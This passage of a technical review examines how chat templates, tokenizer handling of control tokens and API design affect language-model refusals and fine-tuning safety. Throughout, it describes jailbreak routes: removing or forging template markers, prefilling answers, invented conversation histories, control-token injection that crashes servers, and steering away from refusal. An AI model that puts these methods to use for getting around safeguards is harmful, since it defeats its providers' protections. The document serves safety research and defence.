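Models usually refuse harmful requests, so a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests could represent either harmfulness or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two using cases where the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. They compared activations at the last token of the user's message with those at the last token of the template in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

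Zhao and colleagues first removed only the template tokens after the message. Refusals of AdvBench requests fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2. They take this as support for template-anchored alignment. The result also limits the idea, because all three models still refused more than half of the requests without those tokens. These rates come from a phrase search, so they do not measure whether the models gave harmful help.

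At each position, the researchers then averaged the states for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They checked which average the model's mistakes were closer to:

score = cos(h, refused harmful) − cos(h, answered harmless)

Here h is the request's state, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two states that point in the same direction. At the end of the message, harmful requests that the model wrongly answered were closer to the harmful group, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused were closer to the harmless group. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed. The state at the end of the message therefore reflects whether the request is harmful, while the state at the end of the template reflects whether the model will refuse.

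The finding about the first position is more informative than the finding about the second, which is partly guaranteed because the model generates the first word of a refusal from the state at that position. As in Kwon's tests with prefills, a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

A causal test supports the distinction. Zhao and colleagues asked the models to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, pushing the internal state along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", which is itself a kind of refusal. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

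Leong and colleagues trained probes in the template region using harmful requests that the models normally refused and harmless ones that they normally answered, so the probes could not distinguish harm from refusal. The probes' signal was weaker when jailbreaks succeeded, which may mean that the model no longer tended to refuse but still represented the request as harmful at the end of the user's message.

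Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks mainly weakened the refusal signal and left the harmfulness score high, while persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness score. Fine-tuning on 50 to 400 harmful examples made the models comply with new harmful requests but barely changed the harmfulness scores for those requests. The template region may therefore matter less for recognising harm than for turning that recognition into a refusal.

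A safety monitor could use the earlier position to catch harmful requests that the model is about to answer. On Qwen2, a monitor based on the harmfulness score detected 75.0% of successful persuasion attacks, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, detected 17.8%. On attacks that placed the request inside a prepared jailbreak prompt, however, the monitor detected 53.5% and Llama Guard 3 detected 91.4%.

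### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning and ends it with another set of fixed tokens before it answers, so the decision to refuse can form at many more token positions.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) used a linear probe to track refusal through models' reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score rose during the reasoning, levelled off and then fell abruptly at its closing tokens. Better-aligned models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no fall. Here, too, the probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to harmless ones, so the high score during the reasoning may mean only that the model had detected the harm.

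The fall in the score affects behaviour, since switching off a small set of attention heads that lowered the score brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 10%. Yin and colleagues also fine-tuned two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on the 700 safety examples with the largest falls in the score. On JailbreakBench, the ASR dropped from 32.0% to 5.0% for the 8B model and from 31.2% to 3.0% for the 7B model. Training on all 40,000 available examples lowered it to 2.5% and 1.0% respectively.

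In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested how much the written reasoning contributes to refusal. They took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally refused and steered the model away from refusal, using a direction calculated at the end of the prompt.

| Reasoning | Steering | Requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0 |
| Original | Yes | 39 |
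| Removed | Yes | 70 |
| Written under steering | Yes | 94 |
| Written under steering | No | 48 |

With the original reasoning in place, steering reversed only 39% of the refusals, so the reasoning helped to maintain them. Reasoning written under steering helped to reverse refusals, even after the steering stopped. Yang and colleagues give no rate for removing the reasoning without steering, which makes the 70% harder to interpret. These results come from one model, but they suggest that the template region matters less once the model has written text that favours one outcome.

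Reasoning models differ in how early in their reasoning the decision to refuse forms. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, generated several lines of reasoning for each of 1,946 requests and several answers from each line. In all four models they tested, fixing the reasoning made the outcome much more predictable. Among requests where the outcome depended strongly on the reasoning, the first sentence of reasoning often settled it in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome took shape more gradually.

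Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled models may imitate the form of deliberation without its full function. The two models also differ in size and safety training, so distillation may not be the cause. Removing a refusal direction made all four models more compliant, but less reliably than in models without reasoning. It also typically lowered their scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

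*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) proposes a defence that moves the decision back to before the reasoning starts. It trains a classifier on the refusals of a safe model and uses the classifier's predictions to teach a less safe model to assess the request first. If this assessment depends on the template tokens after the user's message, the method could make reasoning models safer in the normal format but also make their safety depend more on that format.

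## Fine-tuning in one template and deploying in another

Companies often fine-tune a finished chat model on data for their own task, such as medical questions or school mathematics. This can weaken the model's refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful. How much they weaken depends partly on the fine-tuning template and on whether the deployed model uses the same one.

### Harmless data, weaker refusals

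In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat for one pass over ordinary instruction data. They used Alpaca, a set of requests and answers generated by an older OpenAI model, and Dolly, whose answers people wrote. GPT-4 then rated each model's answers to the harmful requests in HEx-PHI from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. After training on Dolly, it rose to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 and 12.1% for Llama 2.

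Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what a network learned earlier because both depend on the same parameters. The other is a conflict between training only for helpful answers and safety, which sometimes requires the model to withhold help. None of the training requests calls for a refusal, so the fine-tuning loss does nothing to preserve refusals.

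Adding harmful requests paired with safe answers to the fine-tuning data only partly helps. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 such examples into Alpaca, GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate was 19.7%, down from 31.8% without them. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, so adding more brought no further gain.

Fine-tuning does much damage to safety only if the answers teach the model something new. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, which did far less damage than training it on the original answers. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* found that models also became up to 10.33 percentage points more harmful when the data from their earlier safety training resembled the later task data than when it did not.

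Fine-tuning on Alpaca is a poor example of a realistic project, however. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found that it cut Llama 2 7B Chat's win rate on an instruction-following test from 82.9% to 26.3%. No company would deploy a model that had become so much worse. The researchers therefore chose datasets that improve the model, and the safety problem remained.

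### Pure Tuning, Safe Testing

Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt in training and testing so that it could not affect their comparison, whereas Lyu and colleagues varied it deliberately. Their main experiment trained Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in five templates. Two are plain text with typed labels, one minimal and one with Alpaca's wording. The other three use Llama 2's chat markers. One is minimal, one has Alpaca's wording, and one has a safety prompt, a system message with instructions to be helpful but avoid harmful content.

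They tested every trained model in every template. The harmful requests came from DirectHarm4, 400 requests they wrote in four categories where fine-tuned models often fail. A GPT-4 judge scored the answers on a five-point scale, and only the worst score counted as a successful attack. The table covers the three chat templates at test time. Each cell gives GSM8K accuracy and then the attack success rate (ASR), both in per cent and averaged over three training runs.

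| Training template | Tested in minimal chat | Tested in Alpaca chat | Tested in chat with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 20.3 / 2.8 | 20.6 / 4.8 | 6.5 / 0.0 |
| Minimal text | 31.9 / 7.8 | 27.0 / 9.4 | 23.8 / 0.4 |
| Alpaca text | 21.3 / 4.9 | 32.2 / 11.0 | 24.0 / 0.1 |
| Minimal chat | 33.4 / 11.0 | 24.7 / 20.5 | 30.0 / 1.1 |
| Alpaca chat | 15.6 / 8.1 | 33.1 / 46.4 | 21.8 / 1.0 |
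| Chat with safety prompt | 31.6 / 6.8 | 31.0 / 18.9 | 33.5 / 18.1 |

Within each column, the deployed template stays the same and only the training differs. In all three columns, ASR is highest when the model was trained in the template used for the test. The result is most striking in the last column, where training with the safety prompt raised the ASR with that prompt from 0% to 18.1%, while training in any other template left it at about 1% or less.

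Lyu and colleagues recommend leaving the safety prompt out of training and adding it at deployment, an approach they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". The usual practice is to keep training and deployment as similar as possible. They reason that harmless examples may still teach a model to comply more readily, and that this habit is most likely to appear in the template where the model learned it. Using a different template at deployment should trigger the habit less often, but this is useful only if the model can still use its new skill there.

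Meta had already done something similar when it built Llama 2 Chat. It generated safe answers with a safety prompt, then trained the model on those answers without the prompt. Meta at first supplied a safety prompt by default, but later removed the default because it made the model less helpful. A developer who follows Lyu and colleagues' advice has to keep the prompt, because the model trained with the minimal chat template has an attack success rate of 11.0% without it.

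Switching to a different template does not by itself protect a model. The same model had a higher attack success rate (ASR) in Alpaca chat, 20.5%, than in its own training template. In minimal text, which has no chat markers, its ASR was 34.1%. Replacing one safety prompt with another doesn't reliably help either. With the Self-Reminder prompt, ASR was 0.2% for the model trained in minimal chat but 6.9% for the model trained with Llama 2's safety prompt. Training with one safety prompt apparently weakens the model's response to others.

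### The cost in accuracy

With the recommended pair, which means training in minimal chat and deploying with the safety prompt, accuracy was 30.0%, down from 33.4% in the training template. Training with the safety prompt as well would have given 33.5%. The loss of accuracy is modest compared with the drop in ASR from 18.1% to 1.1%.

Other template pairs lowered the score much more. The model trained in Alpaca chat scored 33.1% in that template but 15.6% in minimal chat, below the 20.3% it would have scored with no fine-tuning. The new skill can depend on the template as much as the loss of safety does, so developers have to test each pair.

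Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison on other models and data. The next table compares models trained with the safety prompt and models trained in minimal chat. Both were deployed with the safety prompt. OpenOrca is a large set of questions with worked answers from OpenAI models, and models trained on it are scored by their accuracy on ARC-Easy, a science test.

| Model and training data | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR, prompt in training | ASR, no prompt in training | Accuracy, prompt in training | Accuracy, no prompt in training |
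|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 0.8 | 27.0 | 4.5 | 73.1 | 72.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, GSM8K | 4.5 | 48.0 | 19.0 | 51.9 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, OpenOrca | 0.8 | 21.5 | 2.5 | 53.0 | 66.0 |

The method lowered the ASR every time, and on OpenOrca the mismatched model was also more accurate. These are single training runs, so the size of that gain is uncertain. Mistral remained far less safe than before fine-tuning. On ChatDoctor, a set of conversations between patients and doctors, the ASR was lower to begin with. It was 3.8% with the prompt in training and 1.5% without it.

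Stopping the training early did not work as well as switching templates. On GSM8K, the attack success rate of a model trained and tested in the same template generally rose with its accuracy, while that of a model tested in a different template stayed low throughout training.

Another option is to add safety examples to the training data, which worked better on requests like those in training than it had for Qi and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 harmful requests with safe answers to GSM8K. With the safety prompt in both training and testing, this cut Llama 2's ASR on DirectHarm4 from 15.8% to 2.5%. The added requests were short and direct, much like those in the test. The researchers then wrote 100 requests that begin like a school mathematics problem and end with a harmful task, and the same model had an ASR of 12% on these. On the same 100 requests, training in minimal chat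 gave an ASR of 5% without safety examples and 4% with them.

The mismatch protects much less well against optimised attacks. With added text that a program had optimised to break Llama 2, the attack success rate with the safety prompt was 2% before fine-tuning and 15% after fine-tuning in the minimal chat template.

### Distillation in chat format and plain format

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, by Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, studies how the template affects this process. It uses three pairs of chat models: Llama 3.1 8B teaching Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 9B teaching Gemma 2 2B, and Qwen2.5 7B teaching Qwen2.5 3B. All the students could already refuse harmful requests.

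The training data was Dolly. For each token of an answer, the student's loss was

L = ½ L_CE + ½ D(p ‖ q)

L_CE is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on Dolly's answer. D is the KL divergence between the teacher's next-token probabilities, p, and the student's, q, so the student learns the teacher's whole distribution as well as the answer in the data.

One version of each student was trained in the model's own chat template, and the other in a plain format with typed headings for the instruction and the response. The main tests used the chat template for both versions. SORRY-Bench and HarmBench measure safety as an attack success rate (ASR), in per cent. Utility is the average ROUGE-L score, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference answer, on four sets of ordinary instructions.

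| Student | Training | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 16.0 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| | Plain format | 19.2 | 14.3 | 23.6 |
| | Chat format | 51.4 | 19.6 | 30.2 |
| Llama | None | 26.7 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| | Plain format | 27.4 | 29.8 | 24.8 |
| | Chat format | 30.9 | 39.8 | 29.0 |
| Qwen | None | 36.3 | 17.7 | 22.5 |
| | Plain format | 34.9 | 17.8 | 24.0 |
| | Chat format | 41.0 | 30.8 | 29.0 |

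On SORRY-Bench, Gemma's attack success rate (ASR) rose by 35.32 percentage points after chat-format distillation and by 3.14 after plain-format distillation. Llama's rose by 4.14 and 0.64 points respectively. Qwen's rose by 4.70 points after chat-format distillation and fell by 1.36 after plain-format distillation. On HarmBench, Llama's ASR rose by 27.57 points with the chat format and 17.63 with the plain format, while Qwen's rose by 13.12 points with the chat format and barely rose with the plain format.

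The plain-format students also gained much less utility. Gemma's score rose by 7.8 points after chat-format training but only 1.3 after plain-format training. The plain-format students may therefore be safer in chat largely because less of their training carries over to it. Consistent with this, Llama kept about half of its utility gain after plain-format training, the largest share of any model, and its HarmBench results also worsened the most.

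Budathoki and colleagues argue that weaker instruction-following does not fully explain why plain-format students are safer. They note that the plain-format Llama had lower utility than a Llama fine-tuned in chat format without a teacher, yet a higher ASR on HarmBench. But the two models differ in training method as well as template. The mixed runs are better evidence. With half of the examples in each format, Gemma kept 93% of the chat-format utility gain but only 65% of the rise on SORRY-Bench. Utility and lost safety therefore do not always increase in proportion, although this student was still much less safe than the plain-format one.

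The researchers also compared each student's refusal direction with the original model's. The cosine similarity was 0.53 after chat-format training and 0.99 after plain-format training for Gemma, 0.75 and 0.97 for Llama, and 0.54 and 0.99 for Qwen. After chat-format training, the average gap between harmful and harmless requests along this direction shrank from 369 to 176 in Gemma and from 118 to 83 in Qwen, but only from 20.4 to 18.5 in Llama.

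So the change affects the student's internal representations as well as the wording of its answers, but it may not be specific to refusal. The harmless requests used to calculate the direction came from Dolly, which was also the training data. If the student has learned to handle Dolly requests differently in the chat template, it will also represent them differently in that template, and that alone would move the direction. Repeating the calculation with harmless requests from another dataset would separate the two effects.

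### Does the student's template cause the loss?

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause. They tested this on Llama and Gemma by giving the teacher and the student different templates. The table shows the ASR in per cent, again with all tests in chat format.

| Student's template | Teacher's template | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
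| Plain | Plain | 19.2 | 29.8 |
| Plain | Chat | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Chat | Plain | 18.3 | 13.4 |
| Chat | Chat | 51.4 | 39.8 |

The student's template alone does not explain Gemma's loss of safety. When the student used chat but the teacher used the plain format, ASR was only 18.3%. Switching the student's template to chat had almost no effect with this teacher, but added about 34 points with the other. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one template depends on the other. In Llama, both matched pairs became less safe on HarmBench, including the pair with no chat template, while both mismatched pairs stayed close to the original ASR of 12.2%.

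The interaction cannot be the full explanation, though, because ordinary fine-tuning has no teacher. Gemma's ASR on SORRY-Bench after fine-tuning on Dolly in chat format was 53.2%, slightly higher than after distillation. Half of the distillation loss is this same fine-tuning loss, so a plain-format teacher must have suppressed most of its effect. Perhaps a teacher using a different format gives the student conflicting targets, and the student learns less. Utility scores for the mismatched pairs would help test this, but the paper doesn't report them.

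The template has the same effect on larger models fine-tuned without a teacher. Fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B in chat format raised its attack success rate on SORRY-Bench from 12.1% to 46.4%, compared with 12.6% after fine-tuning in plain format. The student's template clearly matters, but the experiment with separate templates does not show that it matters more than the teacher's.

Some of the paper's fine-tuning results contain errors. The main table lists an AdvBench ASR of 0.0096% for one Llama model and 0.04% for another, and presents both as large improvements on 2.98%. With 520 requests and scores averaged over two runs, the lowest possible rate above zero is about 0.096%. The entries must therefore be fractions, equal to roughly 1% and 4%, so the second is a loss of safety. Several JailbreakBench entries have the same problem. Gemma's SORRY-Bench result after plain-format fine-tuning is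 28.71% in two tables and 17.80% in a third. The 28.71% figure matches a Llama result, so it may be a copying mistake. The distillation rows do not have these inconsistencies.

Llama's HarmBench result after plain-format distillation is also hard to trust. It was 29.8% in the main experiment, but 12.6% when the researchers reversed the direction of the KL divergence, and 23.1% when half of the examples were in chat format. If chat format causes the damage, more chat-format training should not make the model safer. Gemma's results are more regular, and its SORRY-Bench ASR rose with each increase in the share of chat examples.

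### One explanation for both studies

Budathoki and colleagues suggest training on harmless chat-format answers may overwrite the link between the chat markers and refusal. Lyu and colleagues say they do not understand why their method works, but the same idea would also explain it, because training with the safety prompt teaches the model to comply in the setting where the prompt is supposed to make it careful.

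Other research supports the general point that fine-tuning ties new behaviour to a format. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) found that models start to overfit to the format of a new task at the very beginning of fine-tuning. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect outside safety in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*. Most of the chat models they tested were worse than their base models at finding a sentence hidden in a long text, but removing the chat template restored much of the ability.

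Training in one format can also make a model less safe in another. For both Gemma and Llama 2, training in a chat format reduced safety in a text format more than training in a text format reduced safety in chat. After plain-format distillation, Gemma's ASR on SORRY-Bench rose by 21.1 points in plain format and 3.1 in chat. After chat-format distillation, it rose by 35.3 points in chat and 51.6 in plain format. In the GSM8K experiment, training Llama 2 in minimal chat raised its ASR in minimal text by 22 points, while training it in minimal text raised its ASR in minimal chat by only 5.

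A likely reason is that these models learned most of their refusals in chat format and carry some of them over to other layouts, as the tests with foreign templates suggested. Damaging the chat-format behaviour would then affect every layout that depends on it, whereas damage in plain format would leave the chat-format behaviour mostly intact.

GPT-3.5 only partly fits this pattern. In minimal chat, its ASR on DirectHarm4 was 27.3% before fine-tuning, 22.8% after training in that same template and 36.3% after training with the safety prompt, so matching the templates gave the safest result. With the safety prompt at deployment, GPT-3.5 followed the usual pattern. The explanation seems to work best where the original model refuses nearly everything, because its refusal rate can then fall furthest.

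Saying that fine-tuning overwrites safety behaviour is probably also too strong. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined models whose attack success rate had risen to as much as 85.7% after training on only 100 harmless examples. They converted the internal state at each layer into scores for words that begin a refusal and words that begin a compliant answer. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. A few safety examples were enough to restore refusals.

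Guo and colleagues also report that starting the answer with a refusal phrase halved the attack success rate without any retraining. This is weaker evidence that the original safety training survives, because a refusal phrase has a similar effect on base models that never had safety training. Together, their results still suggest that the new tendency to comply outweighs the old tendency to refuse without erasing it. Changing the template can then restore refusals by weakening the tendency to comply.

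Changing the template at deployment also leaves the behaviour learned in fine-tuning in the weights. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models trained on harmless data mixed with a small share of bad examples. With only 5% insecure code in the mixture, models still behaved badly when asked to format answers as Python strings, which resembled the training data. The paper warns that such models can look safe in standard tests. Lyu and colleagues' recommended model is a milder case, with an attack success rate of 1.1% in its deployed template and 11.0% in the one used for training.

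The same caution applies to inoculation prompting, which creates the opposite mismatch. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the developer trains the model with a system prompt that asks for an unwanted trait, then removes the prompt at deployment so that the model shows less of the trait. *Conditional misalignment* found that text resembling the training prompt could bring the trait back, even when the text meant the opposite.

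Lyu and colleagues assume that the model's owner controls the deployed template and that attackers can only send requests inside it. Under that assumption, fine-tuning in one template and deploying in another is a simple way to keep more of a model's refusals. With an open-weight model, anyone can switch back to the training template or remove the markers, so its developer also needs to measure safety in those formats before release.

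## How tokenizers and APIs keep users inside the format

On a hosted service, most users cannot change the template. Their messages pass through an application and often a provider's API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another), then through the software that applies the template, and finally through the tokenizer. Each step can enforce part of the format. The earlier steps rely on the tokenizer because it determines whether a marker that a user types becomes a real one.

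### One token or six

*SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small open-weight model from Microsoft. By default, the tokenizer converts the marker that opens the assistant's turn into a single control token, number 32001. With one setting changed, it converts the same text into six ordinary tokens, for punctuation marks and pieces of the word "assistant".

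Hugging Face added the setting, called split_special_tokens, to its transformers library in August 2023. When it is on, the tokenizer breaks up the text of a marker like any other text, so a control token can enter the sequence only if software inserts its number directly. It is off by default, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy regards as convenient but a possible security hole. With the setting off, a developer can type a whole prompt as one string, markers included, but anyone else whose text ends up in that string can also write markers that become control tokens. This includes people who never use the chatbot, such as someone who wrote a web page that it reads.

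Yeung shows the same contrast in GPT-4o. The header of a system message takes 3 tokens if the tokenizer recognises the markers and 13 if it does not, but the word "system" is token number 17360 in both cases. In OpenAI's Harmony format, "assistant" is also an ordinary token, while the boundary markers have reserved numbers between 200002 and 200012. A service therefore needs to stop users from creating the control token that turns a role name into a header, but it can let them type the name itself.

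### What applying a template guarantees

Software has to apply the setting to the messages but not to the template. In the safe procedure Yeung describes, the tokenizer first converts the text of each message, treating any typed marker as ordinary characters, and the software then adds the real control tokens around the converted text.

If a program instead joins the template and the messages into one string and tokenizes it once, the setting fails either way, because the string doesn't record who wrote which characters. With the setting off, a marker typed by the user becomes a control token. With it on, the template's own markers are also split into fragments, and the model receives a layout it never saw in training.

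The transformers library also has a function, apply_chat_template, that turns a list of messages into the finished sequence. Willison recommends it and expects it to handle typed markers correctly, but would like to see this confirmed. The function ensures that the template's markers are correct for the model and in the right places, which prevents the accidental omissions described earlier. It cannot ensure that these are the only markers in the sequence unless the tokenizer treats the messages as plain text.

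Tests on working servers suggest that this second condition often fails. In *Token Injection*, presented at the security conference Black Hat Europe in 2025, Ding, Xu and colleagues tested inference servers, the programs that run a model for many users at once. They used chat messages containing unescaped control tokens, which are markers that the software has not converted into ordinary text. On vLLM, a popular open-source server, one text-only message crashed the whole engine. Some other servers also crashed completely, while on others only the sender lost service.

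The crashes came from the server's code and did not depend on how the model interpreted the message. When the code found a control token, it tried to process data that the request did not contain. Ordinary tokens for the same characters would not have triggered the error, so the crashes are good evidence that typed markers were becoming real control tokens, even in properly structured chat messages.

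Ding and colleagues estimate that about 0% of open models have the tokenizer's protection switched on. They add that inference servers fail to start when it is on, perhaps because the servers can't recognise their own markers. The problem also affected commercial cloud services. Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA had fixed theirs by the time of the talk, while Meta considered the problem a fault that harms only the user who causes it. Of six open-source projects, vLLM had fixed the problem, one did not regard it as a vulnerability and four had not responded.

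A crash interrupts a service but does not reveal anyone's data. Ding and colleagues also built a program to search for ways to read or alter other users' conversations, and it found none. But they tested the servers only from the outside, and they think the question needs closer study.

They advise removing or neutralising control tokens in user input. But Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *MetaBreak* that filtering out the exact markers leaves other text that the model treats as similar to them.

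### Who can set what

How much of the rest of the format a user controls depends on the interface. A consumer chat product gives its user a text box. A messages API accepts a list of messages, each with a role, and the provider applies the template. A raw completion API accepts a single string and has the model continue it. Someone with local weights runs all the software themselves.

The table shows who normally controls each part of the sequence. "Customer" means whoever sends the request, which for an API is usually a developer or a company.

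| Part of the sequence | Consumer chat product | Messages API | Raw completion API | Local weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control tokens | Provider | Provider | Customer, if the tokenizer recognises typed markers | User |
| Roles | Provider | Customer, from the roles on offer | Customer | User |
| Earlier assistant turns | Provider | Usually the customer | Customer | User |
| Start of the answer | Provider | Depends on the model | Customer | User |
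| Reasoning text | Provider | Provider, if it encrypts the reasoning | Customer | User |

The first row depends on the provider's tokenizer handling typed markers correctly. If the tokenizer does not, anyone who can enter text can insert control tokens and use them to create new roles and turns.

Anthropic's older Text Completions API belongs in the third column. An Anthropic migration guide shows that customers had to type the system text and a label for each speaker themselves, and could also write the start of the answer. In the newer Messages API, the system text has its own field and each message has a stated role. Anthropic's Python library dropped the older API in August 2026.

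*ChatBug* provides evidence that the choice of interface matters. Jiang and colleagues removed GPT-3.5's markers through Azure and, in another test, replaced its template with Vicuna's. Replacing the template produced about the same attack success rate (ASR) as removing the markers, at 86.2% by phrase search and 77.7% by the judge. They could not run either test on Gemini or Claude, whose APIs did not let users change the markers.

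Gemini and Claude may have depended on their templates for refusals as much as GPT-3.5 did. The missing results leave this open, because the interface kept customers from testing the models without the templates. That restriction gives a hosted service some protection, since an attacker can't use a weakness that the interface doesn't expose.

With the same APIs, the provider controlled every marker, but customers could still write in the assistant's field. According to the judge, Claude 2.1 gave harmful answers to none of the 520 requests in the normal format. With a prefill matched to each request, the attack success rate was 83.1%.

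Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried earlier attacks on online services. Attacks that place a false assistant reply inside the user's message worked less well than expected, because the platforms wrapped their own template around the message. This left the false reply inside a user turn, followed by a genuine assistant header. For closed models, whose markers are secret, Zhu and colleagues consider it infeasible to insert control tokens directly through a chat product. A messages API gives attackers more control, since customers can arrange roles and turns without knowing the markers.

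### Restrictions on prefilling

Anthropic's Messages API used to let customers prefill an answer by ending the list of messages with one in the assistant role. The API left that message open, and the model continued it. Anthropic recommended this to developers moving from the older interface.

Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, no longer accepts prefills, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* states that the same applies to all Claude 4.6 and later models and to Claude Mythos Preview. The API returns an error, so the prefill never reaches the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model covered in *Prompting best practices* that predates the change.

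Anthropic says it made the change because newer models follow instructions well enough that most prefills are no longer needed. It acknowledges that some developers used prefills to get around unnecessary refusals, and says a clear request should now be enough.

If an answer breaks off halfway, Anthropic suggests quoting the unfinished text in a new user message and asking the model to continue. This puts the quotation in the user's field, where text weakens refusals far less than at the start of the model's answer.

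An API rule that blocks prefills works whether or not the model can resist them, so it is more dependable than training. But it also stops outside researchers from repeating the earlier prefill tests on newer Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4, which usually continued harmful answers after 100 supplied tokens, has been unavailable through the API since June 2026. Its successors may be more resistant, or their weights may still have the weakness, but there is no public way to measure this.

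The restriction also covers only the last message. Anthropic still lets customers add assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation.

### Conversation history from the client

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so in a typical messages API the client, the program on the customer's side, has to send the whole conversation again each time. In a conversation with two user messages, the client supplies the messages m₁ and m₂ and the assistant's first reply, a₁, and the provider adds the markers. The model may have written a₁, or the customer may have changed it or made it up, but the same text produces the same token sequence either way.

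The Microsoft paper *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (2025) calls the misuse of this freedom a Context Compliance Attack. The attack changes only the conversation history, whereas many earlier jailbreaks needed long, carefully written prompts or a program that searched for an effective string of characters. The paper includes a real conversation in which Phi-4, another Microsoft model, gave instructions for making a weapon.

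A correct template and a careful tokenizer can't prevent this, because every marker is genuine and in its proper place, and only the claim that the assistant wrote a₁ is false. A provider can check that claim if it keeps its own copy of the conversation or attaches a signature to each reply, a code that no longer matches if someone changes the text.

Most consumer chat products can store the conversation on the provider's server, since the provider runs the whole application. A company that builds its own chatbot on a messages API also has to choose where to store the conversation. If the company's server stores it, users can only add new messages. If the user's browser stores it and sends it back each time, users can rewrite the assistant's messages, even without direct access to the API.

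In November 2026, Anthropic began offering to store conversations on its own servers. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe a feature called message threads, still in testing, in which the API keeps the conversation and each later request contains only the new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. Anthropic introduced the feature to make requests smaller and responses faster. Because the feature is optional, anyone can still send an invented history in the usual way.

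### Encrypted reasoning

With reasoning models, the history also includes the model's reasoning. When a model pauses to use a tool, it needs its earlier reasoning to continue properly, so the next request has to include that text. Customers could train a rival model on the reasoning if they could read it, or prefill it if they could write their own.

Anthropic encrypts its models' reasoning. The API returns it as a thinking block, which customers store and send back unchanged but cannot read. Since releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic has provided only summaries of the reasoning for its newest models.

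According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, even though thinking blocks were encrypted, a customer could edit the conversation before a block and get Claude to print the reasoning inside it. The API now checks that the system prompt, tools and messages before each block are the same as when the model produced the block, and rejects the request if they differ.

The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies by default only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most abuse from them. On several of these models, a block also works only in the account that produced it or a linked account, which makes stolen or shared transcripts less useful.

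Anthropic says the check is meant to prevent distillation, which large operations had carried out through thousands of fake accounts. Distilled models can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards, so the check is partly a safety measure, but its main purpose is not to stop customers from inventing assistant turns.

The check makes it harder to alter a conversation that already contains reasoning, because a customer who changes an old reply will normally get an error if a later thinking block depends on it. But the customer can ask the API to drop the affected blocks, and the model then continues from the edited history without its old reasoning. An invented history with no thinking blocks contains nothing for the API to check. So although the check can confirm that a piece of reasoning belongs to a particular conversation, it can't establish that every assistant message there is genuine.

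Many developers edit the conversation history to shorten old messages and save space, insert reminders, or change the list of tools halfway through a task. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* tells them to keep the conversation append-only, which means adding to the end and changing nothing earlier. Developers can still change the instructions by adding a system message partway through the conversation, an option Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026.

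This gives customers more control over roles, though less over earlier turns. Because a system message can now appear in more places, an application could more easily put third-party text in one by mistake. The API can check that a system message is in a permitted position, but only the application can track where its text came from.

### Harmony on a server and on a laptop

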